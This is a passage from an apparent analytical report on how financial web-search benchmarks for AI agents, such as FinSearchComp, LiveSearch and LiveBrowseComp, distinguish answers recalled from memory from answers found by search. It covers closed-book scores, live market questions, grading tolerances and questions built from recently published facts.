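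Even when r is known, f describes only the questions that the model could not answer from memory, which probably concern more obscure facts. The model might have found most of the well-known figures if it had needed to look for them, so f may understate how well it searches for the average question.

Testers can instead remove questions that a model can answer from memory. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional filter for its financial benchmark that keeps a question only if an agent with tools succeeds over three runs and a model without tools fails. All agents then face the same questions, but a different or later model may be able to answer some of them from memory even though the tested model could not.

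### How much FinSearchComp's models could answer from memory

BrowseComp's short answers are often names or titles, while most financial search questions ask for numbers. Hu and colleagues tested seven models without search on FinSearchComp in August 2025. The table shows the models' scores on the fixed questions about global markets, of which 119 were simple lookups and 84 were complex investigations.

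| Model without search | Simple lookups | Complex investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k2 | 23.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 13.1% |
| DouBao | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| DouBao-Thinking | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| ERNIE-X1 | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.5% | 1.2% |

On the separate questions about Greater China, the highest scores were 14.0% for simple lookups and 10.2% for complex investigations. Memory alone was not enough to do well on FinSearchComp in 2025, since even the best closed-book model failed more than three quarters of the simple lookups.

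However, memory could still account for a large part of a weaker agent's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the cleanest comparison, because Hu and colleagues tested it through the same kind of programming interface with and without Google Search:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro, global questions | Without search (k) | With search (S) | f, if it kept every known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookups | 22.7% | 47.1% | 32% |
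| Complex investigations | 13.1% | 25.0% | 14% |

Gemini could answer about half as many questions from memory as it answered with search. On simple lookups, treating 47.1% as a measure of search ability would overestimate f by about 15 percentage points.

Kimi k2 scored 10.7% on the global complex questions without search, and its web version scored the same with search. These equal totals don't show whether search helped. Search may have added no correct answers, or it may have added some while the agent missed others that the model had answered correctly without it. The web version may also differ from the plain model in ways other than search, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for Gemini.

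Hu and colleagues found that some web products gave inaccurate figures because they answered simple lookups from memory instead of searching. A closed-book test would not detect this problem, since it counts only correct answers from memory.

These scores are more than a year old, and no newer closed-book results for FinSearchComp's fixed questions appear to be public. Current scores are probably higher, because newer models have later training cutoffs and recall well-known market data very accurately, and because FinSearchComp's questions and answers have been on the web since 2025. Hu and colleagues did not publish closed-book scores for Grok 4 or GPT-5-Thinking, the two strongest products on the global questions. Grok 4 scored 68.1% on simple lookups with search, but without a closed-book score there is no way to tell how much of that came from memory.

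Models have scored much higher on other closed-book financial questions. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on questions designed to detect memorised market information. Average accuracy ranged from 85.37% on prices to 92.94% on how events had affected the market. These results should not be applied to FinSearchComp, because three of the four question types in *Profit Mirage* ask about trends, relative performance or the effects of events, and none asks for lines in company accounts. But the contrast with Kimi k2's 23.5% shows how much a closed-book score depends on the choice of questions.

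### The Finance Agent Benchmark

Bigeard and colleagues divided the 537 questions in the Finance Agent Benchmark into nine categories. Just over half of the questions are in the three easy categories, which cover finding numbers, finding descriptions and making simple calculations. The harder categories include comparing results with management's forecasts and building financial models.

One question is how gross profit per vehicle at Carvana, an online car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The grader checks for the 2019 figure of $2,852, the 2024 figure of $7,196, the annual growth rate of 20.3% and two reasons for the increase. An answer passes only if it meets every check and does not contradict the expert's answer. In 2025, a model whose training data ended in 2023 might have recalled the earlier figure but would still have had to search for the later one. A model trained in 2026 could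 have memorised both figures and calculated the growth rate from them.

Bigeard and colleagues write that in earlier agent benchmarks it is "often unclear" whether a model retrieved information or memorised it. But all the scores in their main results come from agents with tools, so those results do not provide k.

Llama 4 Maverick averaged only 1.7 tool calls per question and scored 3.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored much more and scored 44.3%. Both scores are averages that give each category equal weight. The difference suggests that an agent could not score well from memory alone in 2025, but this evidence is indirect and weak, because Llama 4 Maverick also misused its tools and may have known less than Claude.

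Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, has since replaced most of the easier categories. Its *Finance Agent v2*, from June 2026, has 927 questions and adds a calculator and a price-history tool. The questions draw on several documents, and the grading is stricter about rounding errors. An answer can earn partial credit, but it scores zero if it misses an essential fact. These changes probably make answers harder to recite, although a model can still recall the numbers that go into a calculation.

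Version 2.1 is the current one. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* gives these standings for November 19, 2026:

| Rank | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 67.66% |
| 5 | Wonder Full | 67.58% |
| 20 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 62.93% |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% |

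The top 20 models are within 6.6 points of one another, so small differences in what they memorised could change their order. If the top two agents each found 65% of the answers they did not know, then by the simple formula a 2.6-point difference in their closed-book scores would produce the 0.91-point gap between them. This is a rough guide because the formula treats each answer as right or wrong, while the benchmark's main score in version 2 gives partial credit.

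### Secret questions about public facts

Vals AI bases the published scores for version 2 of its test on 450 private questions. Another 450 are available under licence, and only 27 are public. Vals AI's *Methodology* explains that the company keeps questions private to stop the test from leaking into AI models' training data.

Keeping the test questions secret hides their wording and the answer key, but not the facts behind them. If a tester asks for one of Carvana's figures, a model that has learned those figures from the company's public reports can recall the right one for that measure and year without searching.

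Keeping the test set private is still useful because it prevents a developer from training a model on the exact test, which could raise the score on every question, including those that require long calculations. It does not prevent the model from recalling public facts, but this is less damaging because recall helps mainly where the model has stored the necessary figures.

It also makes the closed-book score harder for outsiders to check. They could run the 27 public questions without tools, but if the true closed-book score were 20%, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points. With the 450 licensed questions, it would be about 2 points. Vals AI could run the test set itself without tools and publish k beside each model's score, which would not reveal any questions.

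### Grading the evidence as well as the answer

A benchmark can reduce the reward for reciting a number by also giving points for the steps that lead to it. One question in *FinFIRST* asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The answer is 72.45%, but stating it earns only 10 of the 100 points. Identifying the two sources earns 20, extracting the figures from them earns 50, and the calculations earn 20.

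The share of correct answers that lacked complete evidence ranged from 8.70% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 34.62% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Grading only the final answer would not reveal this difference.

Marking an agent's evidence still does not show whether it recalled the answer. An agent that remembers a figure can search for a page that confirms it, cite a complete set of sources and get full marks. This may be acceptable for a firm that needs figures it can check, but it is a weak test of whether the agent could have found a figure it did not know.

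### Whether memory should count as skill

Human analysts also rely on memory. An analyst who knows roughly what a company earns can spot a misplaced decimal point, and one who knows its reporting calendar can go straight to the right filing. On this view, discounting what a model has memorised makes little more sense than testing an analyst only on unfamiliar companies.

*JFinBench* (2026), which uses questions from recent Japanese financial certification exams, offers some support for this objection. Tools improved every model's score, but the models that scored higher without tools also scored higher with them. The paper suggests that stored knowledge "helps an agent decide what to look up". In one case, an agent found the laws in force on the exam's reference date and then correctly answered a question it had failed without tools.

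The link between the two scores does not prove that knowledge improves search. By the formula, an agent with a higher k gets a higher S even if its f stays the same, because it starts with more correct answers. Stronger models may also be better at both remembering and searching. To show that knowledge helps search, a study would need to compare models on questions that none of them can answer closed-book.

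Still, it would be odd to penalise an agent for knowing where to look. The stronger reply to the objection is that whether to subtract anything from the score S depends on what S is meant to measure. A user who looks up only old, well-known figures may care about S as it stands, provided the answers come with sources. But if a benchmark presents S as a measure of search, it gives an agent credit for an ability the agent may not have used.

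The distinction matters for new facts, such as next quarter's accounts, where k is zero and the agent has to find every figure. If the simple formula's estimates carried over from BrowseComp, MiniMax's score would fall from 73% to 51% and DeepSeek's from 70% to 62%. DeepSeek would then be the better choice for new questions, despite its lower BrowseComp score.

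## Live questions graded against current market data

FinSearchComp has 244 live questions, 134 on global markets and 110 on Greater China. Most ask for a share price, such as Bloom Energy's latest closing price. Others ask for an index level or an exchange rate, such as the US dollar against the Thai baht.

Live questions should bring the closed-book score k to zero. The formula S = k + (1 − k)f then reduces to S = f, so the score with tools needs no correction for k.

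### How FinSearchComp writes and grades a live question

Hu and colleagues describe a process with five steps:

1. A financial expert writes a question that a data service can answer, along with the code that requests the figure.
2. Experts run the code and check the result against current market data.
3. On the day of the test, the agents answer after the relevant market has closed.
4. The code fetches the true value.
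5. A language model acting as judge compares the two numbers, applies a tolerance, and awards 1 or 0.

Waiting until the market closes avoids timing problems. During trading, a price can change between the agent's answer and the check. Some data services also lag behind the market, and most services cannot return the price at a particular second.

The tolerance depends on the asset:

| Asset | Answers that pass |
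|---|---|
| Shares and indices in the main markets | The true value, apart from rounding |
| Other regional indices | Anything between the day's low and high |
| Exchange rates | Anything between the day's low and high, plus a buffer at each end |

Exchange rates get the widest margin because data providers quote slightly different rates. Some questions have a fixed margin instead. In one example in the judge's instructions, the true gold price is $3,383.20 and the margin is $0.60 either way, so an answer of $3,382.70 passes.

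If the question asks for several figures, the agent must get all of them right. If the data service returns no numbers, the judge records no score, so the agent is not penalised for the outage.

Hu and colleagues had people review about 400 of the judge's verdicts for each dataset. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 91.5% of the global live questions and 91.7% of the live questions on Greater China. On the fixed questions, agreement ranged from 95.5% to 99.8%.

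The judge's instructions may explain some of the errors on live questions. One worked example asks for Nvidia's opening price, high, low and percentage change. The sample answer correctly gives a fall of 0.59% at the close, then adds that the shares fell another 0.47% in after-hours trading. The example scores this answer 0, treating 0.47% as the percentage change given, even though the same instructions allow extra information. A judge that follows this example could mark other correct answers wrong because they mention after-hours prices.

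The judge's error rate of 8.5% is large enough to affect the scores. If it made mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, an agent that got every question right would score 91.5%. The errors are probably not spread this evenly, because the human experts scored 100% on the live questions. Their answers may have been shorter and easier to grade, or a person may have graded them.

### Results from August 2025

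Hu and colleagues tested 21 systems between August 1 and August 20, 2025. The table compares the live scores of some web products with those of the human experts, who could also search.

| System | Live questions, global | Live questions, Greater China |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 87.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76.9% | 60.4% |
| DouBao | 61.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 51.9% |
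| DouBao-Thinking | 34.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 56.8% |

All seven models without search scored 0 on the global live questions. Hu and colleagues write that such models "uniformly score 0" on the live task, but their full results include one exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.2% on the Greater China questions, which is about two correct answers. It may have guessed luckily, or the correct value may have barely changed since the model was trained. The Hong Kong dollar's exchange rate is a plausible example, because the authorities keep it within a narrow band against the US dollar.

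Hu and colleagues compared four models with and without search. The averages below combine the global and Greater China questions.

| Task | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live questions | 0.3% | 41.1% | 40.8 points |
| Simple historical lookups | 12.0% | 41.0% | 29.0 points |
| Complex historical investigations | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.1 points |

With search, the four models did as well on live questions as on simple lookups, so search helped more on live questions because the models did worse on them without it. For three of the four models, the comparison is between a bare model and a web product, which may differ in more than search.

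Access to a good data source mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3% on the live questions on DeepSeek's own website, but 69.2% on YuanBao, a Tencent product that gives the same model a financial data plugin. The difference was only about 5 points on simple lookups and almost zero on complex investigations. The two products may also use different search engines, so the plugin may not account for the whole difference.

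A question about Walmart's share price shows why a plugin helps. The product's search returned nine sources, including a Tencent database with the correct close of $96.08 for August 27, 2025. Three price-forecast pages gave $96.02, and the previous day's close was $96.05. Either figure would be marked wrong, because the rule for US shares allows only for rounding. An agent limited to ordinary web pages could therefore be wrong by a few cents.

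This makes it hard for a firm choosing an agent to apply the live score to its own setup. A firm that already pays for a market data feed would connect the agent to it, and most of the difference between DeepSeek's website and YuanBao on live questions might then disappear.

Some products also failed because they never started a search. Others relied on outdated pages or chose the wrong figure from conflicting sources. DouBao scored an average of 26.5 points lower across the two markets with its extended reasoning switched on. Hu and colleagues suspect that it overcomplicated simple requests.

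### Newer scores cover only the fixed questions

Developers still report FinSearchComp scores in 2026, but mostly without the live task. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, Bai, Bing and colleagues (2026) give a combined result for the two fixed tasks. They present this choice as standard practice, for consistency with earlier work. Their research agent MiroThinker-H1 scored 73.9%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.2.

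ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page lists a single FinSearchComp score of 70.2% for its Pro model without naming the tasks. Bai and colleagues list the same figure under the fixed tasks, so it probably excludes the live task. Shaw (2026), in *You.com Finance Research API Outperforms Anthropic’s Fable on FinSearchComp T3*, reports that You.com's own product scored 87.29% on simple lookups and 58% on complex global questions, but gives no live score.

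Grok 4's results from August 2025 work out to about 54% across all the fixed questions, about 20 points below the best score in Bai and colleagues' comparison. Live scores for the same models would help to show whether better search or better memory explains the difference. If an agent improved greatly on the fixed questions but hardly at all on the live ones, memory would be a likely cause, although a difference in data access could produce the same pattern.

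The omission may be due to cost and inconvenience, because a live test needs a working data service and same-day grading, while the fixed questions come with an answer key that anyone can reuse.

### How far a value has to move

A question that asks for the latest value does not defeat memory automatically. A remembered value still passes if the current one lies within the tolerance:

|current value − remembered value| ≤ tolerance

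How often this happens depends on how much the value moves, how much time has passed, and how wide the tolerance is. Suppose a stock index's daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%. If the moves are independent and show no trend, the standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of time. After 250 trading days, about a year, it is 1% × √250, or 15.8%.

If the total change follows a bell curve, the chance that the index lies within a small tolerance t of its old value is approximately:

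P ≈ 0.8 × t / (daily volatility × √days)

For a tolerance of 0.1%, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 15.8, or about 0.5%. A model that answered with last year's exact index level would therefore pass about once in 200 attempts. The next table gives the chances for other periods and tolerances, using the full bell curve because the approximation is inaccurate for wide tolerances.

| Age of the remembered value | Within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 5% |
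|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 8% | 68% | almost 100% |
| 20 trading days | 1.8% | 18% | 74% |
| 250 trading days | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

FinSearchComp's rule for major indices is stricter than any of these. If an index stands near 6,000 and the judge accepts an answer rounded to the nearest whole point, the chance that a year-old answer still passes falls to about 0.04%. These figures are rough because real markets have calm spells and sudden jumps, but they show that the tolerance matters a lot. With a 5% margin, a quarter of year-old answers to a live question would pass.

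Interest rates set by central banks stay the same between decisions, and many decisions leave them unchanged. The US Federal Reserve kept its target range at 5.25% to 5.50% from July 2023 to September 2024. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so for about eleven months afterwards it could have correctly answered a question about the current range from memory.

For a rough comparison with the index, suppose a central bank meets eight times a year and has an independent 25% chance of changing its rate at each meeting. A rate from six months and four meetings earlier would still be correct 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A stricter tolerance would not catch these outdated answers, because the old and new values are identical.

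Exchange rates fall in between, partly because the rule for them is looser. In another of the judge's worked examples, which uses invented figures, the dollar trades between 7.1855 and 7.1934 yuan during the day. The previous close of 7.1900 is within that range, so an agent that gave yesterday's rate would pass.

The judge is also instructed to check only the numbers and ignore the dates, because an agent in one time zone may date a closing price differently from the data service. But a model that gives last year's interest rate, and dates it to last year, passes if the rate has not changed. In the gold example, the accepted answer is timestamped the evening before the true value. An analyst would want to know whether a figure was current, even if the number had not changed.

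A tester could keep allowing for time zones and still reject old dates, for example by requiring a date within one trading day of the correct one. For slow-moving rates, the question could ask for the date of the last decision as well as the rate. A model answering from memory would then fail if the central bank had met since the model's training cutoff, even if the rate had not changed. Otherwise, the simplest safeguard is to count only questions whose answer has changed by more than the tolerance since the cutoff.

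### How often yesterday's answer still passes

LiveSearch measures this problem directly. Wang and colleagues store each question with a small program that fetches the answer from a professional data service, and a daily job reruns all the programs. The questions never contain a date and instead use phrases such as "the most recent trading day", so the wording can stay the same while the answer changes.

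The correct answer changed at least once for 76 of the 109 questions tracked from September 14 to 16, 2026. It changed for all 18 questions about US share prices and 45 of the 54 about Hong Kong share prices, but interest rates hardly moved.

They then submitted each day's correct answers as if they were answers for a later day:

| Submitted answers | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 answers, graded on September 15 | 66 of 109 | 43 of 109 |
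| September 15 answers, graded on September 16 | 68 of 109 | 41 of 109 |
| September 14 answers, graded on September 16 | 71 of 109 | 38 of 109 |

More than a third of the answers were still correct after two days. This overstates the risk of models answering from memory, because their training data is usually months old and few share prices would still be correct after that long, though slow-moving rates might be. One question asked for a Chinese deposit rate, which was 1.30% on all three days, and the data service's latest observation was from January 15. GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff is April 30, could have learned that rate in training and answered correctly in September.

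Rounding also hid some price changes. The opening price of one Hong Kong stock fell about 2.6%, from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, but the answer key showed 0.04 every day. For very cheap shares, rounding to two decimal places can leave the answer to a live question almost fixed.

An old answer can become correct again. Four of the September 14 answers failed on September 15 and passed on September 16, in most cases because the value had returned to where it started. A tester therefore can't assume that a remembered answer will stay wrong once the value has moved, and has to compare it with the value on the day of the test.

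Wang and colleagues report current scores for six models with ordinary web search:

| Model | LiveSearch accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

These results are not comparable with FinSearchComp's live scores from 2025 because LiveSearch covers different companies and its builders removed question types that all five models in a trial run had answered correctly. They did not publish closed-book scores for the six models, which would show how many answers the models remembered from training. With about 110 questions, the standard error of each score would be about 4 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

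### Repeating a live test

A fixed benchmark keeps the same answer key from one month to the next, but the answers to live questions change, and their difficulty may change too. In Hu and colleagues' example, Walmart's shares moved by only three cents that day, so an out-of-date price from a stale page would have passed under a slightly looser tolerance. After a large move, the same page's price would fail. Hu and colleagues tested their 21 systems over 20 days, so the systems may not all have faced the same market.

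Wang and colleagues deal with part of this by saving a dated answer key every day. Each key records the value, the period it describes and the request that produced it. Anyone who kept a model's answers from an earlier run can regrade them with that day's key. But a model released in December can't take the September test under the original conditions, because the web pages it finds will be newer.

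Saved keys also show changes that a total score misses. Wang and colleagues compared three agents on 85 questions on September 14 and 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right each day, but 11 questions went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right.

Price changes do not fully explain this. For 29 of the 85 questions, the correct answer was the same on both dates, yet the three agents lost six, three and five correct answers on these questions and gained none. The comparison used one run per day, so it can't show whether the cause was random variation in the agents or a change in what they found online. The researchers left out September 15 because the tool that opens web pages was not working.

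Several runs on each date would help separate these causes. The fairest way to compare models is to run them all on the same evening with the same tools, then repeat the comparison on other days.

### When data services disagree

A live answer key is only as good as the service behind it. Hu and colleagues list several figures that vary between sources:

- Services adjust old share prices for splits and dividends in different ways.
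- Institutions define the earnings in a price-earnings ratio differently.
- Cryptocurrency prices depend on the exchange.
- Providers switch from one futures contract to the next at different times.

They avoid some of these figures and specify a method for others. For share prices, they ask only for unadjusted ones.

An agent that searches well can still be marked wrong because it found a different source. In LiveSearch, some agents took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a data aggregator, which gave 1.247%. Other agents found the official figure, 1.2439%. An analyst might reasonably insist on the official figure, but this kind of error has nothing to do with memorised answers.

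The word "latest" causes a similar problem. If nobody traded a Hong Kong stock yesterday, the LiveSearch answer key treats the last day it traded as its latest session. Some agents instead reported yesterday's volume, which public pages showed as zero. A question can avoid this by specifying the last day on which the shares traded.

Outsiders may also struggle to check the answer key. LiveSearch records the values in its saved keys, but it depends on a proprietary service that other researchers cannot call freely. A fixed question about a company's accounts is easier to verify because anyone can open the filing.

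### Mostly one-step lookups

Live questions are good at ruling out memorised answers but test a fairly small part of an analyst's work. Hu and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs one or two minutes to fetch a current figure and 15 to 60 minutes for a complex historical investigation. They rate the IBM question as easy and count it as a single retrieval step. LiveSearch has the same limitation, since every question in the set that Wang and colleagues tracked needs only one call to the data service.

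All of FinSearchComp's harder questions are among its 391 fixed ones, whose answers are public. The overall score is an equally weighted average of three tasks, so live questions count for only a third of it. Grok 4's global average of 68.9%, for example, comes from scores of 87.3% on live questions, 68.1% on simple lookups and 51.2% on complex investigations. A later model could achieve a higher average by memorising more historical figures, without improving on live questions.

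Publishing live questions does less harm than publishing fixed ones, because the answers expire. But the dataset's format includes a template for the data request and a record of the steps to the answer. A developer could train an agent on these and improve its score on the 244 published questions without making it much better at finding other figures. Changing the companies in each round would reduce that risk, and the templates would make this fairly easy.

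Testers can write harder live questions, but the added complexity can make the answers change less often. For example, a tester could make the question about the S&P 500's best month since January 2010 live by extending the period to the present day. The answer would remain April 2020 until the index rose by more than 12.68% in a single month, so a model could keep answering from memory for years. The answer to a question about the best month of the past twelve would change more often, and the agent would have to compare recent prices to find it.

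## Questions written from recently published facts

A model can't recite the answer to a recent-fact question because the question depends on something too new for it to have learned, such as the revenue of a company that reported its results last week. Unlike live questions, recent-fact questions let testers keep using the same answer key instead of grading on the day, and the writer can include as many steps as they like.

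*LiveBrowseComp*, the source of the closed-book BrowseComp scores discussed earlier, also introduces 335 questions about recent facts in subjects such as films, sport and software security. The set is not financial, but most of its method would work for company accounts.

### How LiveBrowseComp chooses its facts

The builders started from six databases with dated entries and applied these filters:

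1. **Recency.** They removed any event whose core facts someone could establish from information more than 90 days old.
2. **Obscurity.** They scored each event and tried to exclude the famous ones, which models can pick up quickly through later rounds of training.
3. **Stability.** They removed facts that might still change, such as a film's total box-office revenue.

Annotators wrote multi-step questions with one short answer and at least one clue from the past 90 days. Three other annotators tried to solve each question, and the builders dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

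The obscurity scores do not always measure obscurity:

| Database | Subject | What raises an event's score |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT | World news | Builders kept the middle range of an AI model's ratings for audience, fame and impact |
| TMDB | Film and television | Few votes, low popularity, no box-office revenue |
| RAWG | Video games | Few ratings, no score on the review site Metacritic |
| CVE/NVD | Software security flaws | High severity, a known method of attack, a single affected product |
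| SportsDB | Sports matches | "Final" or "championship" in the name, attendance above 50,000, a sport other than football |
| USGS | Earthquakes | High magnitude, tsunami alerts, unusual depth |

The score favours little-known films and games, but for sports and earthquakes it mostly favours important events, which probably receive more coverage.

One question describes an eight-minute film released on March 2, 2026, and one of the clues is a production company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The company's page dates from 2020, so a model could have memorised it. For each recent page in the chain of evidence, verifiers also search for an older page that supports the same fact. If they find substitutes for all the recent pages, they discard the question.

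A question can pass this check even if its answer is old. In one published example, the answer is 2020, the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool, and only a clue leading to it comes from 2026. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires the final answer to each of its 800 questions to rest on a recent fact. A financial benchmark needs this stricter rule because the figure in the answer is what a model is likely to have memorised.

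A shorter window is safer, and the protection is complete only if every tested model's training data ends before the window opens. *LiveBrowseComp* gets this backwards when it defends the 90-day window on the grounds that it exceeds the usual delay in collecting training data. If a model's training data ends 60 days before the builders start work, it may already include facts that are 61 to 90 days old.

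### Lower scores, and whether the questions are just harder

All 11 tested models scored below 2% closed-book. Their scores with search were also much lower than on BrowseComp, as these six examples show:

| Model with search | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
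| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its model-by-model scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of about 29.

The rankings also changed, with GLM 5.1 falling from fourth to seventh and DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last to sixth. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. But most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without that model, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.92. The same three models are in the top three on both benchmarks.

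To test whether the models scored lower because the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not written any of the questions. Participants could use web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. The researchers concluded that the models scored lower because they could no longer rely on memory.

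The human results are good evidence that people find the two sets about equally hard, but agents may not. By the simple formula used earlier, removing memorised answers would lower MiniMax's BrowseComp score by about 22 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by about 8. The actual drops were 32 and 23 points. This comparison is rough because the earlier scores are the best of four attempts, while the scores above are averages of four. The unexplained 10 to 15 points could be because agents found the searches harder, or because memory had also helped them indirectly by suggesting where to look.

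### Old and new facts from the same procedure

A better test of the effect of recency would use one procedure to write questions about both old and new facts. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) does this with Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Wikidata stores facts as triples, such as (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil). A program builds the questions in four steps:

1. It compares two dated copies of the database and keeps the triples that are new or have changed.
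2. It removes entries that are vague, contradictory or uninformative.
3. It turns the rest into questions, such as "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?" Harder questions combine several conditions or replace a name with a vaguer description.
4. It queries the later copy and keeps a question only if exactly one answer fits.

For a one-step question about a subject a and a relation r, the last condition is:

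|{b : (a, r, b) ∈ G}| = 1

Here G is the later copy of the database, and b is any value that it lists for that subject and relation.

The researchers built one set of 300 questions from changes between September and December 2021, and another from changes between May and August 2025. They tested four fairly small open models, with and without a retrieval system that added at most three passages to the prompt.

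| Model | 2021 facts, no retrieval | 2025 facts, no retrieval | 2021 facts, with retrieval | 2025 facts, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.0% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 6.1% | 40.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 7.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |

Memory explains only part of the gap. For the largest model, the formula gives an f of 40% for the 2021 facts and 21% for the 2025 facts, so retrieval found a much smaller share of the 2025 answers that the model did not already know. *LiveSearchBench* acknowledges that the 2025 questions may be harder, and also suggests that search indexes have little coverage of new or rare subjects. Poor coverage should be less of a problem for company accounts if the agent can search EDGAR, where a small company's full report is available as soon as it is filed.

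A later version of the paper, *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, tests models, including leading ones, on 1,000 questions. It attributes failures on one-step questions mainly to retrieval that misses the evidence. On multi-part questions, models also reasoned badly even when they had the right evidence.

The database check can also be wrong. A volunteer may add a fact in 2025 that has been public since 1990, and the program will treat it as new. Because Wikidata is incomplete, a question with only one answer in the database may also have other correct answers.

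An earlier benchmark, *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), deals better with the first problem. It uses the start dates in Wikidata to select only facts whose value changed after a model's cutoff. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, so a model trained before the move would have learned an outdated answer. The benchmark tests reading rather than search, because each question comes with a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

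The multiple-choice version includes the outdated answer as an option. As the questions moved past Mistral-Nemo's cutoff, the model's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The model sometimes answered from its old knowledge instead of the article it was given.

### New facts that models can guess

Models can sometimes guess a fact they have never seen. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) generated questions from major news stories without filtering for obscurity. Nine models scored between 3.5% and 21.5% closed-book on 200 questions about news events from November and December 2025. One question asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela, and many models correctly inferred the CIA from its history of covert operations.

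EvoBrowseComp filters out well-known facts only from the older clues in its questions. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest closed-book scores, 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6.3% and 10.3%, even though it dates from 2025 and so could not have memorised facts from 2026. It may have been better at guessing the answers because Wang and colleagues also used it to write the questions.

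LiveBrowseComp's lower closed-book scores suggest that questions about obscure facts are harder to answer without searching, but its questions also differ in other ways, such as the number of steps. For financial questions, figures that change little over time are a bigger problem than a model's general knowledge.

### A version for company accounts

Suppose a small US valve maker files its third-quarter report on November 12, 2026. The benchmark's builders start work on December 1, so their 90-day window opens on September 2. They ask, "What revenue did the company first report for the three months ended September 30, 2026?"

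| Choice | Filter or check it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A figure published on November 12 | Recency, because the date falls within the window |
| A small company with little press coverage | Obscurity |
| The words "first report" | Stability, because the company may revise the figure later |
| The latest quarter's figure instead of the year-earlier one beside it | Older evidence, because last year's report already contained the year-earlier figure |
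| The words "three months ended" | A single answer, because the report also gives a nine-month total ending on the same day |

*Show Your Work* (2026) is a benchmark based on the latest reports of 45 large US companies. Of its 1,000 questions, 125 test the distinction between quarterly and year-to-date figures, which are easy to confuse. The benchmark supplies the relevant pages, so it does not test search. Nearly all its reports date from 2026, but this is a weaker safeguard against memorised answers than a 90-day window. For example, an annual report from February 2026 came out before GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of April 30, so it could have been in the model's training data.

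Now suppose the valve company's revenue was $14.09 million in the first quarter, $14.31 million in the second and $14.62 million in the third. A model that knows only the first two figures could guess that the third quarter matched the second:

| Question | Correct answer | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $14.62 million | $14.31 million | 2.1% |
| Revenue for the first nine months | $43.02 million | $42.71 million | 0.7% |

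Both guesses would pass with a 5% margin, and the nine-month guess would pass even with a 1% margin, because two thirds of that total is old information. Both would fail if the answer key allowed only for rounding. The company may also have published a revenue forecast in August, which could give a model an even better guess.

The builders could borrow the outdated option from AntiLeakBench and store last quarter's figure beside each correct answer. They could then drop questions where the two figures differ by less than the margin of error, and count how often agents give the old figure on the remaining questions. The agent's tool log would help show whether an old figure came from memory or an out-of-date web page.

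Software could do much of this work. US companies attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their reports, so a program could compare the data on two dates, as LiveSearchBench does with Wikidata, and check that only one value fits each question. Writing clear questions may be harder. In the first three rounds of checks for *Show Your Work*, 87, 76 and 96 questions out of 100 passed, and the rest failed because of their wording.

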